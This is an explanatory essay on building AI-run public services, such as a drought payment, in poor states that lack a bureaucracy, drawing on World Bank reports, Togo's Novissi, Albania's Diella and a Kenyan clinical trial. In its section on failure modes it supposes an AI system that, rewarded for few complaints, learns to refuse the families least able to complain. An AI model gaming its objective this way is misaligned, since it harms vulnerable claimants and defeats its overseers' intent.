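# Building public services on AI before a human bureaucracy exists

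## What does it mean to build a public service on AI with no office behind it?

In an AI-mediated public service, an AI system rather than an official does most of the advising, deciding or processing that a citizen encounters. Such services range from a chatbot that answers tax questions to a system that decides who gets a cash benefit and then sends the money. Rich countries are adding these systems to ministries, courts and clinics that have run for generations. Many poorer countries have few officials, clinicians or teachers to add them to, and some influential organisations now tell their governments that this need not hold them back. According to the World Bank's *AI Offers Lifeline to Developing Economies in an Era of Weak Growth* (2026), AI could let developing countries do in a decade what might otherwise take a century, provided that they close their gaps in power, connectivity,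 skills and institutional quality. In the foreword to the Tony Blair Institute's *Delivering AI Impact* (2026), a senior Indian official sets fewer conditions, writing that countries with "fewer legacy systems to unwind" can build a state for the digital era from the ground up. No state has yet done so across its whole administration.

In an invented example of such a service, a family farms two hectares, three hours by road from the nearest town, and the government has announced a drought payment. The mother dials a short code on a basic phone and enters her identity number, village and crop. An AI system compares the entry with satellite images, rainfall data and phone records, and within a minute it either sends money to the phone or refuses. The district has a government building with a police post and a clerk who registers births, but nobody there has ever handled a drought claim or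 has the authority to pay one.

If the system approves the claim, the family is probably better off than it would have been under any other arrangement likely to reach it in the next ten years. The difficulty comes when the system refuses the claim or a payment stops.

### What an office does besides deciding

A working benefits office would have decided the claim, more slowly and perhaps less fairly. It would also have kept a file of what the family claimed, what evidence it brought, and what it received the year before. An AI service keeps logs too, often more complete than a paper file. But those logs help a district clerk only if the clerk can open and understand them when the system is down.

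An office would have explained a refusal, and someone more senior would have heard an appeal. Both duties usually rest on law. The World Bank's *World Development Report 2026* (2026) notes that administrative law often entitles people to enough information to understand and contest a decision against them, while many AI tools produce outputs that neither their users nor their developers fully understand. Retraining the model can also change outcomes even when the policy has not changed, so two neighbours with similar fields and the same losses can get different answers a month apart. An appeal needs a person who can look at both cases and has the power to overturn one of the decisions.

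A service with no office behind it also lacks institutional memory. Clerks who have worked in a district for fifteen years know which villages flood, which two families share a name, and which rule everybody ignores because it doesn't suit goat herders. According to the World Bank, much of a government's working knowledge sits in manuals, scattered legal texts, old computer systems and the experience of staff. Somebody has to turn it into labelled cases or written rules before an AI can use it. This is a larger obstacle for the drought payment than it may seem, because where no office has ever handled such claims, there are no past decisions to learn from. The builders must train the system on surveys, proxies such as phone use, or another country's cases.

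Offices also pay people, which means checking who they are, handing over the right sum and accounting for it. In the farming family's case, a mobile money network would do most of that.

An office's least visible job is noticing when a rule misfires. A clerk who turns away thirty obviously ruined farmers in a week may call the ministry. A cash programme in Bangladesh gives some idea of what it takes to replace that clerk. The government and GiveDirectly, a charity that sends money directly to poor people, wanted to reach the poorest 21 percent of the population. Researchers compared a model that inferred poverty from phone records with the older method of surveying household assets. By the World Bank's account, the phone model identified only 32 percent of the poor households and the asset survey 52 percent, while handing out the money at random would have reached 21 percent. The researchers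 knew this because surveyors had visited 5,000 households and measured what they consumed, and they could not have learned it from the phone model's output.

### Leapfrogging, from gas lamps to mobile phones

Leapfrogging means adopting a newer technology without first building the older one it replaced elsewhere. In a 1937 essay, "The Dialectics of Progress", the Dutch historian and journalist Jan Romein gave an early version of the idea that a late start can help. On a visit to London, Romein wondered why gas lamps still lit the streets when Amsterdam and other capitals had switched to electricity. London had lit its streets early, and nobody had a pressing reason to replace lamps that worked. The Dutch call this the law of the handicap of a head start.

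Alexander Gerschenkron, an economic historian at Harvard, built a much larger theory on a related idea. Marx had written that less developed countries could see their own future in industrial ones. Gerschenkron (1962), in *Economic Backwardness in Historical Perspective*, thought this at best half true, arguing that a backward country's development could differ from the leader's "by the very virtue of its backwardness". In his argument, as Fishlow (2003) explains in *Alexander Gerschenkron*, latecomers borrowed the most advanced technology they could find and substituted new institutions for the capital, skills and entrepreneurs they lacked. The further behind a country was, the more its government had to do. Germany built large banks to finance its industry, while Russia, which was further behind, relied on the state.

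Gerschenkron's theory does not clearly support skipping the public office. In the theory, a strong institution makes up for missing economic conditions, and in the most backward countries that institution is the state. In the AI proposal, the state's own administration is missing, and borrowed technology would have to make up for it. Gerschenkron's history has no example of that. Fishlow also points out that the theory largely leaves out the many countries whose development failed, and the question of which classes and interests controlled the intervening state. Arguments based on the successes of leapfrogging have the same two gaps.

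A later economic explanation fits new technology more closely. Elise Brezis, Paul Krugman and Daniel Tsiddon argued in 1993 that a radical invention often looks worse at first than the mature method it will replace. Leading countries stay with the mature method because they are good at it and pay high wages. Poorer countries lack that experience, so they adopt the invention and overtake the leaders if it improves.

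Mobile phones are the usual example of a country skipping a stage of infrastructure. In 2000 Nigeria had some 553,000 fixed telephone lines for 122 million people. It now has about 0.6 fixed lines and 91 mobile subscriptions for every 100 inhabitants, according to *Leapfrogging*, an analysis from the Institute for Security Studies' African Futures programme. *Leapfrogging* also explains that richer countries find such jumps hard because every railway, pipe and wire creates people with an interest in keeping it. Nigeria had little copper wire, so few people had an interest in keeping it.

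The comparison with a government office holds only in part. A mobile phone does everything a landline did, so a country that skipped landlines lost nothing its callers would miss. An AI that rules on drought claims takes over one of the jobs an office does, and perhaps some of the record-keeping. If the country skips the office, it has to find some other home for the explaining, the appeals, the memory and the noticing, or go without them. (Mobile money, the other favourite example, skipped the bank branch and leaned on a good deal else.)

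### State capacity

State capacity is a government's ability to carry out its decisions. A minister can announce a drought payment in an afternoon, but the government needs state capacity to get the money to farmers who lost their crop, and only to them. Low state capacity reinforces itself, because a weak state collects little tax and so has little money to pay the officials who would make it stronger.

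AI can raise state capacity, for example by letting a ministry with forty staff decide a million claims. It also uses capacity, since somebody has to buy the system, supply it with data, check it and repair it. The World Bank is hopeful about the gains but warns that governments are prone to deploying AI they cannot govern or sustain, especially in poorer countries. The Tony Blair Institute is keener on leapfrogging, yet it too holds that no government can use AI effectively while the systems it uses to collect data, deliver services and make decisions remain analogue or fragmented. Its historical models, Germany and Japan, also relied on offices. They caught up in the late nineteenth century by adopting proven technologies and quickly building and reorganising state institutions to use them, including by standardising administration.

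### Three starting points

What a government stands to lose when an AI service fails depends on what was there before it.

Sometimes a government adds AI to a working office. Kenya's courts began sending cases to mediators in 2016. Court officers found the mediators by telephone and tracked them in spreadsheets, and finding one could take ten days. Now an algorithm suggests a mediator at once, a court officer makes the final choice, and most cases have a mediator within a day. The system handles more than 10,000 cases a year and more than 1,500 mediators. If it broke, the officers could go back to telephones and spreadsheets, because the courts would still have people who remember how to do the work. Mediation would slow down, perhaps badly, but it could continue.

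Sometimes AI replaces an office that once worked, or takes over most of what its staff did. South Africa's revenue service has partly made this change. Its automated system completed 5.8 million tax assessments in 2025 and paid out more than $580 million in refunds within 72 hours. The service still has tax law, taxpayer files, auditors and a procedure for objections, so it could in principle go back to assessing returns by hand. But that becomes harder with every year of successful automation, because fewer people remain who have assessed a return.

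Sometimes AI provides a service where no office ever did, as in the farming family's district. This is the only case with no earlier system to return to, so officials have no old procedures to revive or former staff to call back. If the AI failed, they would have to set up a human-run service for the first time during an emergency.

The nearest real case is Togo's Novissi programme. When the pandemic came in 2020, the government wanted to get cash to people quickly and without contact, but it had no social registry, the list of poor households on which such programmes usually rely. It built an entirely digital scheme in a few weeks. Innovations for Poverty Action's *Using Mobile Phone and Satellite Data to Target Emergency Cash Transfers* describes how people applied from any mobile phone, entered basic information and immediately began receiving about $15 a month by mobile money, for three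 months. Apolitical's *Novissi* reports that the first phase paid 572,852 informal workers. To extend the scheme to rural areas, researchers then used models trained on phone records to estimate the living standards of about 5.7 million people, some 70 percent of the population.

The government's actual alternative to the models was to pay people according to where they lived. Compared with that approach, the models made 4 to 21 percent fewer exclusion errors, meaning refusals of people entitled to the money. The evaluators also compared the models with a hypothetical full social registry, which Togo lacked, and found that the models made 9 to 35 percent more exclusion errors.

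Novissi was also less ambitious than it first appears. The first phase used no machine learning and determined eligibility from the voter register, which the state already had (Innovations for Poverty Action, 2021). GiveDirectly helped deliver the rural expansion, and the World Bank paid for the surveys and data work. The payments lasted only three months, so the program could mostly ignore the births, deaths, moves, lost phones and years of grievances that a permanent benefit has to handle.

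Most poor states, like Togo, have a thin or uneven bureaucracy, and few have none at all. According to the World Bank, the state can account for as much as 60 percent of formal jobs in low-income countries, although formal jobs there are scarce. The same countries have fewer than 1,000 radiologists between them, about one per million people, against 104 per million in high-income countries. A single government may therefore run a competent tax office in the capital and a usable voter register, but have nobody outside the capital who has ever assessed a drought claim. The three starting points describe services better than countries, and even for a single service the starting point is a matter of degree, depending on how many of the office's jobs somebody already does and how well.

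### Outage, silent error and alignment failure

AI services can fail in three ways that matter here. In an outage, the system visibly stops, as when the mother dials the code and nothing happens. In a silent error, the system keeps running but gives wrong results that look normal. For example, it might mistake a neighbour's irrigated field for the family's and send the same polite refusal it sends to people who really are ineligible. In an alignment failure, an AI system competently pursues something other than what the people responsible for it intend. This would happen if its builders rewarded it for keeping complaints low and it learnt to refuse the families least able to complain.

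Policy writing does not always distinguish silent error from alignment failure. The Tony Blair Institute uses "misalignment" for models that suit the local language or setting badly, which is a source of silent error under the definitions above. Its example of social media feeds is much closer to an alignment failure, since the feeds were tuned for engagement and were very good at it, but spread divisive political content in the process.

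Fallback capacity is the people, records, rules and money that can keep a service running when the government cannot use its main system. Kenya's mediation service has it almost by accident, because the officers who used to do the work by hand are still employed. For the drought payment, someone would have to create it on purpose. That would take at least a list of last month's recipients stored where the district clerk can read it, a rule allowing the clerk to pay them the same amounts again, and the cash to do so. This would not help a family that the system had wrongly refused from the start, because its name would not be on the list.

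## Why would a poor state choose to skip the office?

A minister could sensibly launch the drought payment even knowing that the district clerk has no list, no rule and no cash. The district has never had a drought payment. When harvests failed, its families sold animals, borrowed from relatives or sent a son to look for work in the city, and they can do so again if the system breaks down next year. The AI service would do less than a well-run benefits office, but nobody is offering the district one.

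The case for skipping the office depends on comparing AI services with what would have happened without them. Togo's phone-record models did better than the government's real alternative but worse than a social registry, which the country did not have. Critics of AI services tend to compare them with something like that registry, but the family in the drought district would otherwise have received nothing.

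An example with invented numbers illustrates the strength of the argument. Suppose that 10,000 families qualify every year and that the AI wrongly refuses a quarter of them. A good office would wrongly refuse only a tenth but take ten years to build. By the time it opened, the AI would have paid 75,000 valid claims that would otherwise have gone unpaid. The office would then pay 1,500 more families a year than the AI, so it would need fifty years to make up the difference. A government can also run the AI while it builds the office, which on these numbers would pay more valid claims than doing either alone.

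### Too few people to hire

For some professions, ten years is a low estimate. The World Health Organization (WHO), in *Health workforce strategy & global governance processes*, puts the world's health workforce at more than 70 million and expects a shortage of 11 million by 2030, up from the 10 million it forecast in 2022. Africa had about 5.72 million health professionals in 2024, some 46 percent of what it needs, according to WHO figures in Peoples Gazette's *Africa to face six million health workers shortage by 2035, WHO warns* (2026). That implies a gap of about 6.7 million. WHO projects a shortage of more than six million in 2035, so another decade of recruitment would leave the gap nearly as wide, because the need is also growing.

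African health ministers have adopted a plan to educate, employ and retain at least three million more health workers by 2035, according to Down To Earth's *Africa adopts plan to add 3 million health workers by 2035*. They aim to halve the shortage, so even if they succeed, the continent will still lack about three million health workers. The damage also shows in education, where, according to the World Bank, nearly nine out of ten 10-year-olds in Sub-Saharan Africa cannot read a simple text. Building this kind of expertise can take generations, partly because experienced doctors and teachers have to train the new ones.

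Whatever help AI can give is also worth more where skilled staff are scarce. An extra hour of a teacher's attention or a clinician's judgement is worth most in low- and middle-income countries, according to the Center for Global Development's *Why AI Is Eating the Policy World*.

Outside money is unlikely to fill the gap. Ajay Banga, the World Bank's president, told the Atlantic Council, an American think tank, in 2026 that public finances were squeezed in rich and poor countries alike, and that the old model of relying on them for development was broken. According to the World Bank's transcript, he also reported a record $24 billion raised for the poorest countries. But the Bank has to go back to donors every three or four years, so this money is an uncertain way to pay salaries over thirty-year careers.

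The shortage argument is much weaker for clerks than for clinicians. Gabon's minister for the digital economy, Mark-Alexandre Doumba, writes in *Developing economies should not rush AI automation* (2026) that only three million of the estimated 12 million young Africans who enter the labour market each year find formal jobs. Training a radiologist takes years, but a state could probably teach a school-leaver to check a drought claim in a few weeks, if it had the wages and someone to supervise the work. Running the drought payment without an office is therefore partly a decision about spending.

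### Cheap software and a clean slate

AI is cheap to use and getting cheaper. The World Bank notes that the cost of using the most advanced language models has fallen considerably, and that developers can download and adapt others for free. In Ghana, a mathematics tutor called Rori works by text message on basic phones and costs about five dollars per student. The Center for Global Development reports that FarmerChat, an advice service built by the charity Digital Green, has answered more than 16 million queries from 1.3 million farmers in six countries, at under a dollar per query. Few governments could send agronomists to answer that many queries in person. A low price per query does not guarantee a low total bill for the ministry, however. The World Bank warns that governments which fund AI as one-off projects tend to get poor results at rising cost.

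A late start can also save money and trouble. In *Everyone is betting on leapfrogging AI*, Mohamed Shareef, a former minister who led the building of the Maldives' digital public infrastructure, argues that countries building shared identity and payment systems today have no old identity system to retire, no proprietary payment network to unpick, and no incompatible databases from the 1990s. In early 2025, Rwanda launched eKash, a state-owned national payment switch built on open-source software and designed from the start to connect with other systems. But Shareef's argument is about software, and a state is worse off without clerks who have spent fifteen years in their districts.

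A poor state might also skip the office to reduce petty corruption. An official who can approve a claim can also ask for a share of it, whereas an AI system can't pocket money and a mobile payment goes directly to the family. This is a good argument, but the World Bank's examples support a different one, that AI can help auditors and investigators who already have jobs. In Brazil, models use municipal audit data to predict which local governments are at higher risk of corruption, so that federal auditors know where to look. In Ukraine, a tool from Transparency International flags suspicious public contracts and sends citizens' complaints to law enforcement. Neither case shows that removing the clerk prevents bribery, and whoever enrols the farmers or edits the list of eligible villages could still demand a bribe.

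### A century's progress in a decade

The World Bank's boldest claim, a century's progress in a decade, concerns medical, legal, educational and agricultural services for "underserved billions". It bases the claim on the scarcity of expertise and the speed at which AI spreads. By its estimate, the steam engine took about 80 years to reach lower-income countries, electricity 40 and the internet 20. Middle-income countries accounted for half of ChatGPT's traffic within six months of its launch.

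Those figures measure how fast people adopt a tool, not how fast a clinic or a court improves. Adoption is also uneven. In April 2025 nearly 25 percent of internet users in high-income countries used ChatGPT, compared with 0.7 percent in low-income countries. The World Bank acknowledges that definitive evidence of better services at scale is hard to find. In its most optimistic scenario, AI raises potential growth in developing countries, the rate their economies can sustain, from 4.1 to 4.9 percent a year. After ten years, an economy would be about 8 percent larger than it would otherwise have been. Access to advice could well improve much faster than income, but these numbers don't amount to a century of progress.

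The Bank's practical recommendations are more cautious than its slogan suggests. It prefers small AI, meaning tools that do one narrow job or can run where power and internet access are poor, and it wants governments to adapt them to local conditions. To extend services, it also prefers predictive AI in the back office to generative AI at the front line. Predictive AI produces a forecast or a score, while generative AI produces text, speech or images. For the drought payment, a back-office system would forecast which districts were about to lose their harvest so that officials knew where to send money, while a front-line system would talk to the mother about her claim.

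The Bank has good reasons for this preference. Governments in poorer countries cite weak connections, missing local languages and a lack of digital skills as the main obstacles at the front line, whereas in the back office the problem is mostly bad data, which a ministry can work on centrally. An official can also review a forecast before anyone acts on it. But the kind of AI the Bank prefers makes an existing administration more productive, so the Bank's advice gives limited support to a government that hopes to do without one.

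Bill Gates makes a moral case for speed. allAfrica's *Bill Gates Urges Early AI Rollout in Africa to Narrow Health Gap* (2026) reports a speech he gave in Butaro, Rwanda, on 22 July 2026. He argued that AI would normally go to the countries whose customers could pay for it, and called this "a great injustice". He said Africa has the most overloaded health workforce in the world, so tools that help health workers make decisions, cut delays and show where patients need more support would save many lives there. Like the Bank, Gates was describing help for staff who are already in the clinic. He also praised Rwanda for cutting maternal and child mortality by more than 80 per cent each since the turn of the century, and most of that period came before today's AI tools existed.

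The Bank's chief economist, Indermit Gill, shares the urgency. In the foreword to the *World Development Report 2026*, he recalls that Britain was about four times richer per person than India at the start of the Industrial Revolution and ten times richer by the end of the twentieth century. On this view, waiting harms poor countries, as it has before. Gill therefore advises them to let richer countries worry about whether AI might eventually destroy the human race.

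This division of labour is defensible, because a ministry with forty staff can do little about how foreign companies train their most powerful models. But an alignment failure in a benefits system could ruin a district without threatening humanity, and a country that has skipped the office has more reason than most to think about it, since nobody there can take over the work. Gill does take a related risk seriously, dependence on a single foreign supplier, and recommends buying from several countries and making the systems interchangeable.

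### Does the mobile-money story carry over?

Reuters' *IMF chief urges developing nations to accelerate AI adoption* reports that Kristalina Georgieva, who heads the International Monetary Fund, has compared leapfrogging with AI to developing countries' earlier success with mobile payments. She limited the comparison to countries that move fast and expand their electricity supply. In October 2025, when asked whether poor countries could leapfrog into AI as Africa had into mobile money, Banga replied, "I'm not certain that is completely clear to me." Shareef quotes the answer, which Harris (2025) reported the same week in *World Bank Chief 'Not Certain' Developing Nations Can Leapfrog With AI*.

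Banga later gave reasons at a conference in Singapore in May 2026, transcribed in the World Bank's *The 1.2 Billion Jobs Challenge*. Large models, Banga argued, need a great deal of computing power, electricity and data, plus people who know how to use them, and very few emerging markets have all four. Banga had once asked people who expected digital technology to transform places with no power supply how they planned to charge a phone, "by connecting it to the sky with your finger?" The Bank wants to bring electricity to 300 million more Africans by 2030 and had reached about 50 million.

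Most of this applies to building or hosting large models, which the drought payment does not require. The mother can reach a model in a distant data centre by text or voice call, so the district needs a phone signal and some way to charge a phone. The need for skilled people is harder to remove, and Banga's own example of small AI includes several. A nurse in a rural Indonesian clinic photographs a rash and sends the picture to a doctor whom ten clinics share. The doctor runs it through an app, which either suggests an ointment or refers the patient to a regional hospital. The clinic also has a diagnostic practitioner and a midwife. AI lets one doctor serve ten clinics here, but the clinics, the doctor and the hospital all have to exist first.

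Shareef distinguishes AI from mobile money. Mobile money could spread quickly because countries without much of a banking system had nothing to switch from, whereas AI depends on chips, models and data centres that a handful of American and Chinese firms control. Kazakhstan's plan for a supercomputer stalled when the United States held up the export licence for its chips, and Malaysia announced a national AI system on Huawei chips, then retracted the statement under pressure. Shareef argues that a latecomer can still leapfrog in governance. It can choose good rules and well-designed public systems at the outset and, having no domestic AI industry to protect, can help write international AI rules.

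This is a strong reply to governments that want their own national model, but a weaker one to governments that only want to buy a working service. Governance may also be harder to leapfrog than Shareef suggests. A parliament can pass an excellent data protection law in a year, but someone then has to carry out inspections, investigate violations and issue fines. The World Bank finds that countries at every income level struggle to enforce such laws, and that regulators in low-income countries complain of inadequate budgets far more often than those in rich countries.

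Doumba, Gabon's minister, wants states to automate more slowly. He warns of "premature automation", by analogy with the economist Dani Rodrik's idea of premature deindustrialisation, in which poor countries lose factory jobs before they have had the full benefit of them. He argues that a state that automates on top of paper registries and fragmented payment systems will multiply its errors, and may destroy office jobs before other work appears. Without naming any, he points to automated systems that excluded people entitled to benefits because the registry was incomplete, and to others that governments switched on before anyone could appeal. He says governments should digitise and link records before they automate decisions, and build the capacity to govern a system before they extend it to everyone.

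The obvious drawback of sequencing is that people have to wait for help. If the drought district has to wait for complete digital records, its families may go through three more droughts without a payment, and no newspaper will report that as an AI failure. But the wait need not be long. Togo already had a voter register and a mobile money network, and it built Novissi on them in a few weeks. For a single service, a government might satisfy most of Doumba's conditions with one decent list, a way to pay and a person who hears complaints.

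### When absence stops being the right comparison

The counterfactual argument works when a family that gets nothing from the AI is no worse off than before. In the first year, that is roughly true of a family refused a cash payment. Medical advice can leave a family worse off from the start, because a wrong dose can do more harm than no dose, and a mother told that her child's fever is nothing to worry about may put off a trip to the clinic that she would otherwise have made.

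The longer a family relies on the payment, the more it can lose if the system fails. Suppose the money has come in each of five bad years. The mother keeps fewer goats because she no longer needs them as insurance, and the cousin who once lent the family money has put it into a shop. If the system fails in the sixth year, the family is worse off than a neighbouring family that never had the payment. The district had no service before the AI arrived, but families could fall back on livestock and relatives, and people let such arrangements go when something better seems dependable. The change comes faster if the government makes the digital route compulsory or closes whatever else it was running.

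The state's alternative to the AI also changes over time. It is no service in the first year, but by the fifteenth it is whatever the state would have built in the meantime, which may be a modest office with trained staff. If a finance ministry cuts nursing college admissions in response to a diagnostic app, the country will lack nurses a few years later partly because of the app, so it would be wrong to credit the app with filling that gap.

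In the invented example, a government that gave up its planned office for good would lose 1,500 payments a year from the tenth year on, which would barely reduce the AI's lead. But if the system broke down in a drought year and nobody could take over, all 7,500 payments would stop at once, for families who had sold their goats. The harm would depend much less on the system's average accuracy than on how long it stayed down and who was left to step in.

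A government can find out fairly cheaply whether it is still fair to judge its AI service against having no service. It would need to know whether people still have and use the ways of coping they had before the service, and whether it is training at least as many nurses, teachers and clerks as it had planned to train without the service.

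## How far have governments gone, and do the services work?

Few governments could run that check today, because few have an AI service that citizens depend on. Much of what governments call AI use consists of officials asking chatbots to shorten documents.

### What governments report

The broadest evidence comes from a World Bank survey for the *World Development Report 2026*. The Bank sent questions to authorities in 129 economies. Sixty answered at least one part, and 57 answered the core part for national digital agencies. Of those 57, twelve were low-income economies and twelve were lower-middle-income. Governments with nothing to report had little reason to reply, so governments overall are probably less advanced than the results suggest.

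Most of the governments that replied use AI in some form. The World Bank's *How are governments using AI?*, published in September 2026, reports that 44 percent of AI use inside government is individual and ad hoc, such as a public servant looking something up or having a chatbot summarise a file. It is not quite clear what the 44 percent counts. The report also finds that about a third of governments in upper-middle- and high-income economies say their internal use is still ad hoc. If both figures count governments, roughly 14 of the 24 poorer governments had only individual, ad hoc use.

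Ad hoc use is fairly safe in one respect, since an official whose chatbot stops working can go back to reading the file. But it does little to build state capacity, because what the official learns about the tool stays with that official. Only 17 percent of the low- and lower-middle-income group had formal guidelines for AI use, and none of the low-income economies had an enterprise licence, which gives staff official accounts with privacy protections. Staff there who want to use AI will mostly type government business into public chatbots.

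Governments also know little about how well their systems work. The World Bank found that more than half of the agencies surveyed had no mechanism for evaluating AI performance, and that 80 percent of low- and lower-middle-income countries had either none or a basic one. A basic mechanism monitors the rollout and counts users, while an advanced one might include an independent audit or an assessment of service quality. For the drought payment, a count of users would show that thousands of people had dialled the code, but not how many of the families refused payment had lost their crop.

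Procurement records suggest a similar pattern. The Bank used a language model to sort more than six million public contracts and found that 88.7 percent of the AI systems were for governments' internal functions. Only 7.6 percent used generative AI. Its sample of contracts for front-line systems included 1,443 from high-income countries and 36 from low-income ones. Contract records leave out free tools and donated systems, so poorer countries may be using somewhat more AI than these figures suggest.

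Poorer countries have still found inventive uses for AI. Uganda has an assistant that answers civil servants' questions about personnel matters, the Philippines uses predictive AI to find taxpayers who may be under-declaring their income, and the Democratic Republic of Congo uses AI to help mark state examinations. Burkina Faso has an assistant that helps citizens navigate the country's laws. Of the four, Burkina Faso's assistant comes closest to serving the public without an official in between, but it gives information and doesn't make decisions.

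### Rwanda, Albania and the Gulf

Some governments have announced much more. In January 2026, the Gates Foundation and OpenAI, the company that makes ChatGPT, announced Horizon 1000, a pilot that aims to reach 1,000 African primary care clinics by 2028, beginning in Rwanda (OpenAI, *Horizon 1000*, 2026). They committed $50 million in money, technology and technical support, or about $50,000 a clinic. They want the tools to help health workers follow complicated guidelines and spend less time on paperwork. They set no targets for the years before 2028, so progress by late 2026 is hard to judge.

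Rwanda already has 58,000 community health workers for such tools to help. They bring basic care to people's homes. In Mwulire, a sector east of the capital, they carried out up to 65 percent of malaria screenings and provided up to 82 percent of malaria treatments over six months, according to health ministry figures in allAfrica's *Bill Gates Tours Rwamagana Projects Expanding Access to Healthcare* (2026). Mwulire also has a new health centre for more than 37,000 residents, and the government is introducing electronic records for the community workers. Horizon 1000 therefore adds AI to an existing service, as Kenya's courts did with mediation. If the models went down, the workers could still test patients for malaria and treat them.

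Albania has attracted more attention for an AI system that does less. In September 2025 the government gave ministerial rank to the system, called Diella, to fight corruption in public procurement. Diella started out as a chatbot that the state's information technology agency developed with Microsoft and OpenAI technology (Pérez 2026, *Ministra albanesa creada con IA para combatir la corrupción termina envuelta*).

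More than a year later, the system in which Diella is to do this work does not exist. In *Modeli i ri i Prokurimit të Përqendruar*, a late-2026 page from the government's Media and Information Agency, Prime Minister Edi Rama says that work on a new electronic procurement system is ready to begin. Diella would compile a file on each company from more than 40 public registers, so bidders would no longer have to collect documents. It would also help write technical specifications, set price ceilings and examine bids, but people would still make the decisions.

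The timetable is unclear. The economy minister, Delina Ibrahimaj, aims to bring AI into procurement by autumn of next year, according to the Media and Information Agency's *Inteligjenca artificiale në prokurimet publike*. But according to the headline of Abc News' *Fondet do gjurmohen nga tenderi te fiskalizimi*, from 7 October 2026, the minister promised to start within the autumn. Rama's remarks fit the later date better.

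Albania, too, is adding AI to a working office. It has a procurement agency, a central purchasing body that receives help from the United Nations, and a procurement law it has been aligning with European Union rules. By Rama's figures, the share of procurement procedures held without competition fell from 31 percent in 2012 to 2.4 percent last year. Rama was using those figures to make a political case, but if they are roughly right, most of that drop came before Diella existed.

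The agency that built Diella is under investigation over an alleged scheme to rig tenders, as ABC Color's *Escándalo de corrupción salpica a Diella, la ministra creada con IA* (2026) reports. Even if the allegation is never proven, it illustrates a weakness in the hope that AI will end corruption by replacing clerks, because a public agency still has to choose the suppliers, write the rules and hold the passwords.

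The Gulf states have more money to spend on AI-based public services than almost any other governments. According to the World Bank, the United Arab Emirates has put AI executives into its federal bodies and created a single federal authority for AI, data and digital government, while a Saudi platform connects data from more than 60 public agencies. Africanews (2026) reports that both countries rank near the top of an index of governments' use of AI, and quotes an Accenture executive on the goal of an "invisible government" whose services feel seamless. The ranking reflects investment in infrastructure, data and staff, and does not show whether residents get better decisions.

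These governments also already have working offices, which they may in time begin to replace, as South Africa's revenue service has partly done. A rich state that automates too much can hire people back, at least while some of them remember the work. The Gulf is therefore a poor model for a country where a district has only a police post and one clerk.

### The Penda Health trial

The most careful evidence so far on whether such tools help the public comes from Kenya. Penda Health runs private primary care clinics in and around Nairobi. Its patients see clinical officers, who hold a three-year diploma rather than a medical degree.

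*Generative AI-enabled clinical decision support system in primary care* (Agweyu, Mwaniki and colleagues, *Nature Medicine*, 2026) describes a randomised trial in 16 of these clinics. The trial assigned 52 clinical officers to use a tool called AI Consult and 51 to work without it. The tool is built into the clinics' electronic records. As an officer filled in a record, the tool sent the notes, without the patient's name, to OpenAI's language model GPT-4o, then displayed a green, yellow or red signal depending on how serious a problem the model had found. Officers could read the advice, copy parts of it into the record or ignore it.

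Between April and July 2025 the researchers enrolled 9,691 patients and phoned them 3 and 14 days after the visit. They counted treatment as a failure if the patient came back with the same symptoms, needed unplanned hospital or emergency care, or suffered harm such as a missed diagnosis or a wrong prescription. A panel of Kenyan family doctors judged each case without knowing whether the officer had used AI.

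Treatment failed for 102 of 4,693 patients (2.2 percent) with AI and 94 of 4,654 (2.0 percent) without it. The raw failure rate was therefore slightly higher with AI, but the main result was an adjusted odds ratio of 0.77, meaning the odds of failure were about 23 percent lower with AI. The 95 percent confidence interval ran from 0.55 to 1.08, where 1 means no difference, so the trial is consistent with a large benefit, no benefit or a slight harm.

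The raw rates and the adjusted ratio can conflict because the ratio accounts for each patient's clinic and officer. The researchers randomised officers rather than patients, so the two groups of patients were spread unevenly across the clinics. At the Zimmerman clinic, 1,088 patients saw an officer with AI and 401 saw one without. At the Pipeline clinic, the numbers were 90 and 585.

An invented example shows how this can happen. Suppose the tool cuts the rate of treatment failure from 4 percent to 3 percent at a clinic with sicker patients, and from 2 percent to 1 percent at a clinic with healthier ones. If 800 of the 1,000 patients in the AI group go to the first clinic, and 800 of the 1,000 in the other group go to the second, there will be 26 failures with AI and 24 without, even though the tool helps at both clinics. Agweyu and colleagues do not say that this happened at Penda, but the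 uneven spread of patients makes it the most likely explanation. The adjusted figure is the better guide, though it is still too uncertain to establish a benefit.

Any benefit was probably small. The researchers estimated about five fewer failures per 1,000 patients, with a plausible range from 13 fewer to one more. They had optimistically designed the trial to detect a halving of the failure rate. Alastair Denniston, one of the researchers, points out in the University of Birmingham's *AI clinical support tool improved clinician decisions in real-world primary care trial* that many primary care patients have conditions that clear up with little treatment, so even much better clinical reasoning may barely change their outcomes. Hospital admissions and deaths are even rarer than treatment failures, and a trial might need more than 100,000 patients to detect a modest effect on them. The Penda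 trial recorded 27 admissions and 6 deaths, and independent reviewers attributed none of them to the tool.

The records did improve. Doctors who reviewed 2,000 of them rated the diagnoses, treatment plans and completeness of the notes higher when the officer had used AI, with odds ratios of about 1.7 for each. Some of that improvement may reflect better writing rather than better care, since officers could copy the tool's text. The researchers found no clear difference on several specific things they checked, including antibiotics for fever, treatment of high blood pressure and diagnosis of malnutrition in children.

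The model cost about $0.04 per patient, and patients in the AI group spent about $0.15 less on antibiotics. That saving more than covered the cost of running the model, but not necessarily the cost of the records system, computers and training. The Gates Foundation paid for the trial. OpenAI gave Penda computing credits and technical advice but had no part in the study's design or analysis.

### What the clinicians did with the advice

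For a state without clinicians, the most informative part of the trial may be a review of 1,000 red alerts, in which the model had found a critical problem in what the officer had written. The doctors on the panel judged the advice definitely or mostly safe and appropriate in 918 cases, neutral in 40, and unsafe or inappropriate to some degree in 42. Officers followed the advice fully in only 195 cases, partly in 573 and not at all in 232. In 716 cases, the panel thought the officer's choice about whether to follow the advice was not clinically justified.

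The officers arguably failed to use a good deal of sound advice, but the trial didn't test what the model would tell a mother describing her child's fever over the telephone. The model was commenting on notes that a trained person had written after talking to and examining the patient. About one red alert in 24 also came with advice that the doctors thought unsafe or inappropriate. Unlike most mothers at home, a clinical officer can at least question such advice.

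OpenAI has released much stronger models since GPT-4o. Agweyu and colleagues call their results a benchmark for a particular moment and expect newer models to reason better. A repeat of the trial today would probably produce fewer unsafe alerts. It is less clear that treatment failures would fall much, because a stronger model alone would not get officers to follow good advice, and many of the patients would have recovered anyway.

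An earlier study of a nearly identical tool, covering about 40,000 visits in the same network of clinics, had more encouraging results. According to Agweyu and colleagues, records became more complete and officers followed clinical standards more closely, which led to fewer errors in diagnosis and treatment. The findings are compatible, because the earlier study measured the quality of care and the trial measured whether patients got better. Someone who read only the earlier study could easily have expected too much from the tool.

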